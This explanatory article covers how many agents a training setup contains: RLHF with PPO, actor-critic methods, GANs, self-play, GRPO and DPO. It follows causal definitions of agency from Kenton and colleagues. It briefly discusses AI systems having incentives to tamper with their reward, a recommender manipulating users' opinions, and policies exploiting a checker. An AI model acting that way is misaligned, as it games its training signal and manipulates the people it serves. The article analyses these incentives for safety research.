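# Counting the agents inside a machine-learning training setup

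## The parts of a training setup and what each one optimizes

Many machine-learning systems learn from other machine-learning systems. A company that wants a helpful chatbot cannot write down a formula for helpfulness, so its engineers train one network to score answers and another to write answers that score well. Engineers have built image generators and game-playing programs with similar setups, in which two or more learned components supply each other's training signal. Researchers describe these components as agents, or as players in a game, with objectives that compete or cooperate. How literally we take this description matters in practice because some methods for predicting what an AI system has an incentive to do start from a list of the agents in it.

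The number of agents can be unclear in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Its last stage commonly uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps at least four networks in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists them. The policy writes answers. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, kept for comparison. The reward model, also frozen, scores the answers, and the critic predicts the score. One could count four agents by including every network, two by including only those still learning (the policy and the critic), or one, on the ground that only the policy's output reaches a user.

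Counting networks is the least promising of these, since the number depends partly on the memory budget. Santacroce and colleagues ran all four roles (policy, critic, reference model and reward model) on a single base network. They added two small sets of weights, one for the policy and one for the critic, and switched them off to recover the reference and reward models. With Llama 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, this version had an average win rate of 55.5% with GPT-4 as judge, against 50.7% for a version with separate networks. When the policy and the critic also shared one set of add-on weights, the rate fell to 46.5%. On a smaller model the separate networks did best, but the fully shared version again came last. Training the same weights on two losses (a loss is the number that training pushes down) seems to be a worse problem than running four roles on one frozen base.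 It therefore makes more sense to identify a part by its role and its loss than by whether it has its own block of memory.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions, largely by having it imitate example answers. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

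For the preferences, annotators see a prompt $x$ and two answers, and choose one. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

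The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the set $D$ of comparisons:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

If the two answers score the same, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. It measures how well the reward model agrees with past choices, and contains no term for what a policy will later do with the scores.

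The policy, $\pi_\theta$, has a different objective. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $D_x$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. OpenAI's researchers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied this penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps climbing while the answers stop improving. The price need not stay constant. For the Chinese language model that *Baichuan 2* (2023)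 describes, engineers started $\beta$ at 0.2 and let it decay to 0.005, a fortyfold cut.

*HetRL* (2025) gives the following order for one round of PPO. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference model computes the probability it would have given each token, the reward model scores each answer, and the critic produces its predictions. The round ends with updates to the policy and the critic. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for running such training efficiently, counts six calls to four models per round, and only two of the six change weights.

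Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which also returns rewards, except that developers train the reward model on human judgments instead of finding it ready-made. The analogy fits well when the reward model is frozen, but less well when developers repeatedly gather new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, because the "environment" then changes in response to the policy.

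### Actor and critic

The critic in PPO comes from an older family of algorithms, the actor-critic methods, in which the policy goes by the name of actor. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a version with a single step. The critic outputs a list $Q$ with one number for each available action, its estimate of the reward that the action will bring. The actor picks an action $A$, the action changes the state of the world $S$, and the state determines the reward $R$. Write $Y = Q(A)$ for the critic's estimate of the action taken. Then

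$$\text{the actor maximizes } Y, \qquad \text{the critic maximizes } W = -(R-Y)^2.$$

The true reward $R$ appears in the critic's objective but not in the actor's. The critic is trained only to predict $R$, so correctly predicting a low reward fully satisfies its objective.

Suppose two actions give rewards of 4 and 1, and the critic estimates these rewards as 3 and 5. The actor takes the second action because its estimate is higher, and receives 1. The critic's squared error is 16, and its update lowers that estimate to 1. The actor now takes the first action and receives 4, the critic raises its estimate from 3 to 4, and the process stops. The actor and critic have together found the better action, although neither is trained on a loss that directly targets high reward.

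In tasks with many steps, the critic predicts the sum of later rewards, usually with distant ones discounted. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) distinguishes two ways the critic can relate to the actor. In some methods, the actor is trained to increase the critic's estimate, as in the example, so errors in the estimate lead directly to errors in behaviour. In others, the critic only supplies a baseline, and the update uses the difference between the reward and the critic's prediction, called the advantage. For an answer that earns a reward of 10, the advantage is 3 if the critic predicted 7 and −2 if it predicted 12. A poor baseline makes learning noisier but does not bias its direction.

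PPO in RLHF is closer to the baseline kind. Its critic, $V_\psi$, has weights $\psi$ and minimizes the squared error

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\psi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer up to token $t$, and $G_t$ is the reward still to come, less the KL penalties. The advantage is $\hat A_t = G_t - V_\psi(s_t)$. (Common implementations blend some of the critic's own predictions into $G_t$, so its errors are not entirely harmless.) If $\rho_t$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data, PPO maximizes the average of

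$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by the fraction $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction. This keeps each step small without changing what the policy is trained towards.

Even for this one algorithm, accounts differ on what the critic is. Lambert describes it as an additional copy of the language model, while Santacroce and colleagues describe it as a copy of the reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is often a "value head", a small extra output on the policy's own network.

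### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a similar wiring and a more hostile relation between its parts. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, for instance an image, and a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample is real. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

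$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of real samples and $p_z$ is the distribution of the noise. The expression is high when $D$ gives real samples a probability near one and generated samples a probability near zero. Updates to the discriminator raise the expression, and updates to the generator lower it. The generator affects only the term on the right, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the ideal case where there is no limit on what either network can represent, the game settles where generated samples have exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator assigns every sample a probability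 of one half. Actual networks are not guaranteed to reach this point.

In practice, engineers usually change the generator's loss. When the discriminator is confident that a sample is fake, say $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, the original loss is nearly flat and the generator learns almost nothing from it. Engineers therefore have the generator minimize $-\log D(G(z))$, which has the same aim but is 99 times as steep at that point. Grosse (2022) points out in the lecture slides *Differentiable Games* that with this loss the two objectives are no longer exact opposites.

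Pfau and Vinyals showed that a GAN is an unusual actor-critic method. In this framing, the environment tosses a coin to decide whether to show a real image or the actor's image, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is the critic, which predicts the reward, and the generator is the actor, which is trained to raise the critic's prediction. But the actor can't affect the coin toss, so changing its images never increases the reward, and the critic learns to lower its prediction for the changed images. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the actor's actions do affect the reward, and the two losses are usually complementary. The same actor-critic structure can therefore produce cooperation or conflict depending on the environment, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring rivalry from a diagram of which component scores which.

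### Self-play

In self-play there is one network and it plays both sides of a game. Let $u(a,b)$ be the payoff to the side that plays $a$ against an opponent that plays $b$. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta,\; b\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[u(a,b)\big],$$

where $\theta'$ is a copy of the weights $\theta$, either the current weights or an earlier version, that the update treats as a constant. That last condition is essential. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that plays itself has an expected payoff of exactly zero whatever its weights are. If the gradient ran through both sides at once there would be nothing to improve. The learning comes from pretending, for the length of one update, that the opponent is somebody else.

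DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. In each game, a single set of weights plays both sides. It serves as both actor and critic for each side, because the network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates who will win.

### The parts side by side

The parts differ most in whose data they learn from and in when they hold still.

| Part | What its updates aim at | Whose data | When updated, when frozen |
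|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (RLHF) | High reward-model score, less the KL penalty | Its own answers | Updated every PPO round; frozen once training ends |
| Reference model (RLHF) | Nothing during this stage | None | Frozen throughout PPO |
| Reward model (RLHF) | Agreement with annotators' choices | Pairs of answers that people have compared | Updated before PPO; frozen during it; sometimes retrained between rounds |
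| Critic (RLHF) | Small error in predicting the remaining reward | The policy's answers and their scores | Updated alongside the policy; discarded afterwards |
| Actor (actor-critic) | High estimate from the critic | Its own actions | Updated alongside the critic; frozen in deployment |
| Critic (actor-critic) | Small error in predicting reward | The actor's actions and their rewards | Updated alongside the actor |
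| Generator (GAN) | High "real" probability from the discriminator | Its own samples | Usually alternates with the discriminator |
| Discriminator (GAN) | Telling real samples from generated ones | Real samples and the generator's samples | Usually alternates with the generator |
| Learning side (self-play) | Winning against the copy | Games against the copy | Updated after each batch of games |
| Opponent copy (self-play) | Nothing of its own | None | Frozen within an update; refreshed from the learning side |

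A critic that trains alongside the policy may start first. Baichuan 2's critic trained alone for 20 steps before the policy began to change, presumably because a policy that starts learning from an untrained critic learns mostly noise.

Several popular variants of PPO change the number of parts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the critic was dropped because it takes substantial resources to train. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that PPO needs about 40 bytes of memory per model parameter for its four networks, while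 GRPO needs about 20 for the policy and the reference model. GRPO still needs rewards. In mathematics and programming, they often come from a checker, such as a set of unit tests, which replaces the learned reward model. The checker is an ordinary program that gradient descent does not train, though it can be wrong and a policy can exploit it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model by other means. It trains the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons, with the loss

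$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of the reward model's scores. There is no longer a separate reward model to hold in memory. When counting objectives, it is less clear whether the reward model has gone or has moved into the policy, though there is now only one loss and one set of weights being updated.

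Developers can also replace human annotators with AI judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training, in which the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value. A developer can use a copy of the policy as the judge, so that the same weights write and grade the answers. Self-play also uses one set of weights in two roles, but here the roles are supposed to check each other.

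### Some terms from game theory

Grosse starts by observing that several networks trained at the same time on different objectives resemble players in a game. Four terms recur in research on this idea, and a children's game, matching pennies, can illustrate all four. In it, two players each lay down a coin; one wins a penny if the faces match, and the other wins it if they differ.

A *best response* is the choice that best serves a player's objective, given what the others do. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads, the player trying to match should show heads too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response. In matching pennies, this happens only when both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, as when one player wins the penny that the other loses.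 In a *leader-follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. If matching pennies is played this way, the player who shows a coin first always loses.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the earlier example with two actions that give rewards of 4 and 1, suppose the critic starts with estimates of 0 and 1. The actor takes the action with reward 1, and the critic's prediction for that action is exactly right. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can improve its own objective by changing alone, yet the actor never tries the action with reward 4. Practical algorithms add some random exploration to escape such equilibria.

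The terms also fit training less well than they fit the coin example. A gradient update is usually only a small step toward a best response, and a frozen part does not respond at all. PPO against a frozen reward model has the move order of a leader-follower game, since the reward model's weights are fixed before the policy starts to adapt. But a true leader considers the follower's reply when choosing, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not account for how the policy will respond. Calling the parts players adds very little when they all share one loss, because the game is then perfectly cooperative and, as Grosse notes, essentially reduces to ordinary optimization.

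### Three meanings of "optimizer"

Much of the disagreement over how many agents a training setup contains arises because the word "optimizer" covers three different things. To a programmer, the optimizer is the gradient-descent routine, a few lines of code that compute how the loss depends on the weights and adjust the weights accordingly. A GAN may use two copies of this routine, one for each network, but nobody proposes counting the copies as rival agents.

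People also call a part with its own loss an optimizer, as in "the discriminator maximizes its accuracy", but this is shorthand. The discriminator takes in an image and outputs a number, and the routine changes its weights to increase its accuracy. Pfau and Vinyals use the same shorthand when they describe models that each minimize a "private loss function".

Finally, a trained network might itself perform a search. With no change to its weights, it might generate candidate actions internally, compare them by some standard of its own and output the best one. The alignment literature calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. AlphaZero does not quite qualify, because its search over moves is a hand-written program that calls the network from outside. Whether a network contains such a search depends on its internal workings, which its training loss does not reveal. A network with its own loss may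 have learned only a large collection of fixed responses that involve no search.

Freezing a part's weights separates the gradient routine, the part's loss and any internal search. It stops the routine and makes the loss irrelevant, but leaves the search running. Under the Kenton group's causal test for agency, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The test gives different results for a policy in training and the same policy once frozen.

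### One agent or two

The choice among these descriptions affects, for example, the results of incentive analysis. This method uses a causal diagram to identify which features of the world an agent has reason to control as a means to its objective. The analyst marks one variable as the agent's decision and another as its utility, then examines the variables on the paths from the decision to the utility.

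Kenton and colleagues applied the single-agent method to the one-step actor-critic system, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a concern with them in 2019. If the analyst treats the critic as the only agent, on the plausible grounds that the actor just follows its advice, the state and the reward lie off the path from the critic's decision to its utility. The analyst will then wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence either, even though training drives it towards rewarded states. If the analyst instead treats the whole system as one agent, which chooses the action and has the reward as its utility, the analysis shows an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. If the analyst treats the actor and the critic as two agents, each with its own utility, the single-agent method does not apply, and the analyst would need a concept of incentive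 that captures what the two bring about jointly.

Kenton and colleagues accept both the two-agent diagram and the one-agent diagram as accurate, at different levels of detail. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) say in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument that the coarser diagram is legitimate. An analyst can therefore start from the same few lines of code and conclude that the system has an incentive to tamper with its reward, conclude that it doesn't, or get no answer, depending on how many agents the diagram includes.

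## The case for counting one agent per objective

Kenton and colleagues propose choosing between these diagrams by experiment. The analyst changes how the world responds to a part's outputs, gives the system time to adjust, and checks whether the part behaves differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. The firm therefore counts as an agent and the rock does not, even though the rock blocks the pipe effectively.

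Some earlier definitions depended only on what a system actually does. Laurent Orseau and two co-authors proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by citing an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock might count as an agent under this definition, since the objective of blocking water fits everything it does. They add that the definition is of little use for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. Their own test works for such a system, as long as someone can change the consequences of the choice and watch how the system responds.

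For most training setups this experiment yields one agent per objective, so an actor and a critic with different losses make two.

### Mechanisms and what they respond to

The standard illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse makes a choice $D$ to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its new position $X$ matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Going right succeeds with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$ and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

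$D$, $X$ and $U$ are *object-level variables*, which take a value in each trial. Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that determines how that variable depends on the variables that directly affect it. Here $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is the distribution of the cheese, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule.

An experimenter can intervene at either level. Lifting the mouse into the left square during one trial sets $X$ without changing the mouse's rule. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four, trial after trial, changes $\tilde X$. A mouse that learns from experience will then start going left, which now wins the cheese 70% of the time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the same distinction in terms of timing. An intervention on the mechanisms comes before the players settle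 on their policies, so they can adapt to it, while an intervention on object-level variables comes afterwards and leaves the policies unchanged. In machine learning, a network's weights are the mechanism, and its output in one episode is an object-level variable. The weights can adapt to an intervention only if the network is retrained.

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not influence one another. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in every country, whatever the country's mountains are like. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because they are looking for arrows from one mechanism to another, as when a decision rule changes because the ice has changed.

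Such an arrow does not yet identify a goal, however. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters only because it affects who gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore single out *terminal* edges. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has made everything directly downstream of $W$ ignore $W$.
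- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once the experimenter has made everything directly downstream of $V$ ignore $V$.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal. It meets the first condition because nothing lies downstream of $U$, and the second because a mouse whose choice no longer affected its position would have no reason to adjust to the cheese. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the ice would make no difference to what the mouse should do.

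Two algorithms turn these ideas into a count. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by holding all the variables fixed except two, varying one of the two, and checking whether the other moves. It repeats this for every pair, then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge, and as a utility if its mechanism sends one out. Variables that terminal edges connect, directly or through a chain, belong to the same agent. (Algorithm 3 translates in the other direction, from a finished diagram of decisions and utilities back to the mechanisms.)

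Decisions that lead to the same score form one group, and each group counts as one agent. Without this grouping, a language model that writes a 500-token answer would absurdly count as 500 agents, because each token is a separate decision. All 500 decisions lead to the same score, so they count as one agent. But grouping also wrongly counts two different agents as one when they have the same objective.

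Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities hang together in one group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation, including situations that seldom arise.
3. An agent breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so that it never switches for no reason.
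4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can set each mechanism to any function of its inputs.

The best-response assumption is strong for neural networks, which take small gradient steps and may stop short of the best choice. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that causal models of this type describe equilibria and leave out the learning dynamics, including the cycles that can occur when several learners adapt at once. The test therefore counts agents in an idealized version of training that has run until nothing more changes, a state that two networks never reach if they keep cycling in response to each other.

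### Two payoffs and a critic

The most relevant example for counting agents is the one-step actor-critic system. The actor maximizes the critic's estimate of its chosen action, $Y=Q(A)$, and the critic maximizes $W=-(R-Y)^2$. If the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, then after training the critic's estimates are 1 and 0, and the actor takes the first action.

Now swap the payoffs, with various parts of the system frozen or free to retrain:

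| Experiment | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice | $Y$ | $R$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 1 and 0 | First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped payoffs, both retrain | 0 and 1 | Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped payoffs, critic frozen | 1 and 0 | First | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Swapped payoffs, actor frozen | 0 and 1 | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original payoffs, estimates reversed by hand | 0 and 1 | Second | 1 | 0 | −1 |

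The payoffs influence the actor only through the critic. When the payoffs change, the critic adapts even if the actor is frozen. If the critic is frozen instead, the actor keeps taking an action that now has a payoff of zero, while still scoring well on its own measure, $Y$. In the last row, the payoffs stay the same, but the actor abandons the better action because the estimates have changed.

This establishes that the two parts respond to different things, but to show that they have different goals, the experimenter has to alter their utilities. If the actor's utility becomes $Y=-Q(A)$ while the critic's estimates stay at 1 and 0, the actor switches to the second action, where it gets 0 instead of −1. It would still switch if $W$ ignored $Y$, but would have no reason to switch if nothing depended on its action, so the edge from $\tilde Y$ to $\tilde A$ is terminal. If the critic's utility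 becomes $-(R-Y-1)^2$, the critic does best by reporting one less than the true reward, so its estimates shift to 0 and −1. The edge from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde Q$ is also terminal. No terminal edge connects the actor and its utility to the critic and its utility, so Algorithm 2 returns two agents.

The table takes for granted that the critic learns what both actions pay. Jørgensen and colleagues build this into their equations for the same example. With two possible states, 0 and 1, their critic reports

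$$Q(a) = (1-s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1,$$

where $s_a$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the probabilities of a reward in each state. If the first action always leads to state 0 and the second to state 1, payoffs of 1 and 0 give estimates of 1 and 0. Exchanging $r_0$ and $r_1$ reverses the estimates, and so does exchanging where the actions lead. The critic thus responds to the mechanism of the state as well as to that of the reward.

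Without exploration, a critic that learned only from the actions the actor took could get stuck after the swap. It would lower its estimate of the first action to 0, and an actor that breaks ties in favour of that action would keep choosing it. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the payoffs don't influence the actor.

### Christiano's objection and the reply

Christiano's concern, which Kenton and colleagues report from private correspondence, was that a reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as its only agent gives the wrong incentives. To see where the diagram goes wrong, one needs the rule for reading incentives from it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ by asking whether it would matter if the agent's decision could influence $X$ separately from everything else. Formally, there is such an incentive if, for every optimal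 policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, $\mathcal U$ is its total utility, and $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would give it. The same work proves that a single-decision diagram allows such an incentive if and only if $X$ lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility.

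In the actor-critic diagram, the critic's decision $Q$ feeds into $Y$, which feeds into the critic's utility $W$. The state and the reward also feed into $W$, but the path to them starts at the actor's action $A$. The diagram has no arrow from $Q$ to $A$ because the critic's estimates shape the actor's rule over many episodes, not its action within one. An analyst who treats $A$ as an ordinary variable therefore finds no path from $Q$ to $W$ through the state or the reward, and reaches the wrong answer.

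Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong and that their experiments would have shown this. The actor's rule changes when someone reverses the critic's estimates or alters $Y$, so $A$ is a decision, and its mechanism isn't fixed as the ice's is. This convincingly explains why the answer was wrong, but it doesn't give the right one, because the path rule does not cover the two agents in the corrected diagram. A safety analyst who wants to know whether the system will tamper with its reward needs more than an accurate count of its agents.

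### When the reward model stands still

Kenton and colleagues published no agent counts for RLHF, GANs or self-play. Their definitions suggest answers, but someone who drew the diagrams differently could defend other numbers. The nearest published case to a frozen reward model is a recommender system that optimizes a model of its user.

*Agent Incentives* begins with a recommender that earns reward for each click. Its choice of content affects the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. As a remedy, the paper proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. In the diagram, the user's changed opinions then no longer lie on any path to the reward, so the incentive disappears.

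Kenton and colleagues show that whether it disappears from the system depends on where the user model came from. Companies commonly fit such models to records of past behaviour. If users started to react to angry posts by clicking on more of them, a model fitted to new records would predict more clicks for angry posts, and a recommender trained on those predictions would show more of them. The way users' opinions change would thus affect the predicted clicks and, through them, the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender may be influencing people in a goal-directed way. *Agent Incentives* anticipates part of the problem, noting that the model must predict what the *original* user would click, for instance by learning from posts offered one at a time. But the diagram looks the same either way, and the difference shows only in the mechanisms. Kenton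 and colleagues conclude that this kind of graphical analysis can be trusted only when no mechanisms except those of the decisions have incoming arrows.

Timing also determines whether the reward model in RLHF counts as an agent. Suppose annotators prefer short answers, and the reward model learns to score short answers highly. If annotators switch to preferring long answers before the reward model is trained, its scores will change and the policy will learn to write long answers. The reward model then adapts as the critic did, with its Bradley-Terry loss in place of $W$, so it counts as an agent. If annotators switch after that training, the reward model stays the same and the policy keeps writing short answers. The reward model is then part of the environment, like the ice in the mouse example.

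PPO's own critic also has a loss of its own and adapts during training, so it adds one more. The counts for the common variants are then:

| Method | Change comes before reward-model training | Change comes after it, before policy training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3: reward model, critic, policy | 2: critic, policy |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 2: reward model, policy | 1: policy |
| GRPO with a fixed checker | No reward model to train | 1: policy |
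| DPO | No separate reward model to train | 1: policy |

The table omits reference models because they have no objective at this stage and stay the same whatever happens. If the change comes after all training, the frozen policy does not adapt either. Developers who retrain the reward model between rounds of PPO repeatedly return to the middle column, and for them the reward model is an agent throughout.

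The critic's inclusion in this table shows how little it takes to count as an agent here. In its pure form, PPO's critic supplies only a baseline, so the best policy is the same whatever the critic predicts, yet the critic counts as an agent just as the policy does. By the same reasoning, any predictor is an agent while it trains. *Agent Incentives* models a program that predicts students' grades as a decision-maker whose utility is accuracy. Counting this way is consistent and helps identify what training pushes each part towards, but a count of three agents is not evidence that any of them plans or searches.

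### Rivals with one number between them

A GAN looks like an easy case. If engineers replace the cat photographs in the training data with dog photographs, the discriminator learns to accept dogs, and the generator then learns to make them. If they freeze the discriminator before the swap, the generator keeps making cats, because real photographs do not enter its loss. This matches the actor-critic pattern and suggests two agents.

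The utilities are hard to write down as separate variables because each determines the other. In the original GAN, the discriminator maximizes the same quantity that the generator minimizes. Suppose the discriminator assigns a real image a 0.8 probability of being real and a generated image 0.3. Its utility is $\log 0.8+\log 0.7\approx-0.58$, so the generator's must be about $+0.58$. Algorithm 1 would have to vary one utility while holding the other fixed, which is impossible. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise that the variables in a diagram should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one should rule out a value of another.

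Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one that wants as few as possible. If a diagram has a separate utility variable for each agent, the connection between those variables is logical rather than causal, which breaks the assumptions behind causal diagrams. They instead keep a single variable for the number of bicycles and treat each utility as a function of it, outside the diagram. They define an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to some such function. Under this definition, the discriminator responds to the GAN's objective and the generator responds to the negative of that objective, so each can be a separate agent.

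Combining this remedy with Algorithm 2 would give the wrong count. With a single variable for the shared quantity, terminal edges would run from its mechanism to both the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm would then place both in one group and count them as one agent, even though they compete with each other.

A more practical way out is to define each utility as the number that the part's own update routine uses. An engineer can edit the generator's loss in the code without changing the discriminator's, so the two utilities can vary separately on this definition. Treating them as separate is more natural with the usual change to the generator's loss, which makes the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$. Suppose the discriminator assigns probability 0.8 to a real sample and 0.3 to a generated one. Its utility would be the same if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, but the generator's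 utility would fall from $\log 0.3\approx-1.20$ to $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$. Two seems the right count for a GAN if the analyst reads the objectives from the code and not from the single formula in which textbooks present them.

In self-play, the two sides share a decision rule. They make different moves and have opposite payoffs, so a diagram of one game contains two decisions and two utilities. But the test requires a separate mechanism for each decision, and the same weights determine both. If the rules of rock-paper-scissors are changed so that rock beats everything, both sides learn to play rock together. Nobody can hold one side's current rule fixed while the other side adapts, because both use the same rule.

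Self-play training treats the opponent as a frozen copy of the policy during each update. Only one policy adapts, and it has one objective, so the count is one even though the game has two players. If the network also learns to predict the winner, as AlphaZero's does, that prediction has its own loss and the count is two. If engineers instead train two separate networks against each other, each side has its own mechanism and counts as an agent.

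### Shared goals and the choice of variables

Counting by objective fails most clearly when two agents share an objective. In an assistance game, a human and a robot both act to satisfy the human's preferences, which the human knows and the robot has to infer from what the human does. Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithms to a version in which each makes two decisions and both share one utility. Algorithm 1 finds the correct arrows, but Algorithm 2 groups all four decisions into one agent, part human and part robot. They call this result incorrect and trace it to the assumption that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate group. A condition on what each decision-maker can recall might separate the two, but they leave this for later work.

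Separate agents with the same goal can behave differently from a single agent, as a small game from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents could also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Engineers who train two networks on a common reward could see joint training stall in the same way, and counting the networks as one agent would hide that possibility.

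The algorithms can also miss an agent that affects its utility only through another agent's decision rule. This matters for policies that might influence a reward model's later training.

A more general limit is that the answer depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Omitting the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. Omitting correctness instead keeps the blueprint as the decision but makes the thermometer the utility. All three diagrams are sensible descriptions of the same situation.

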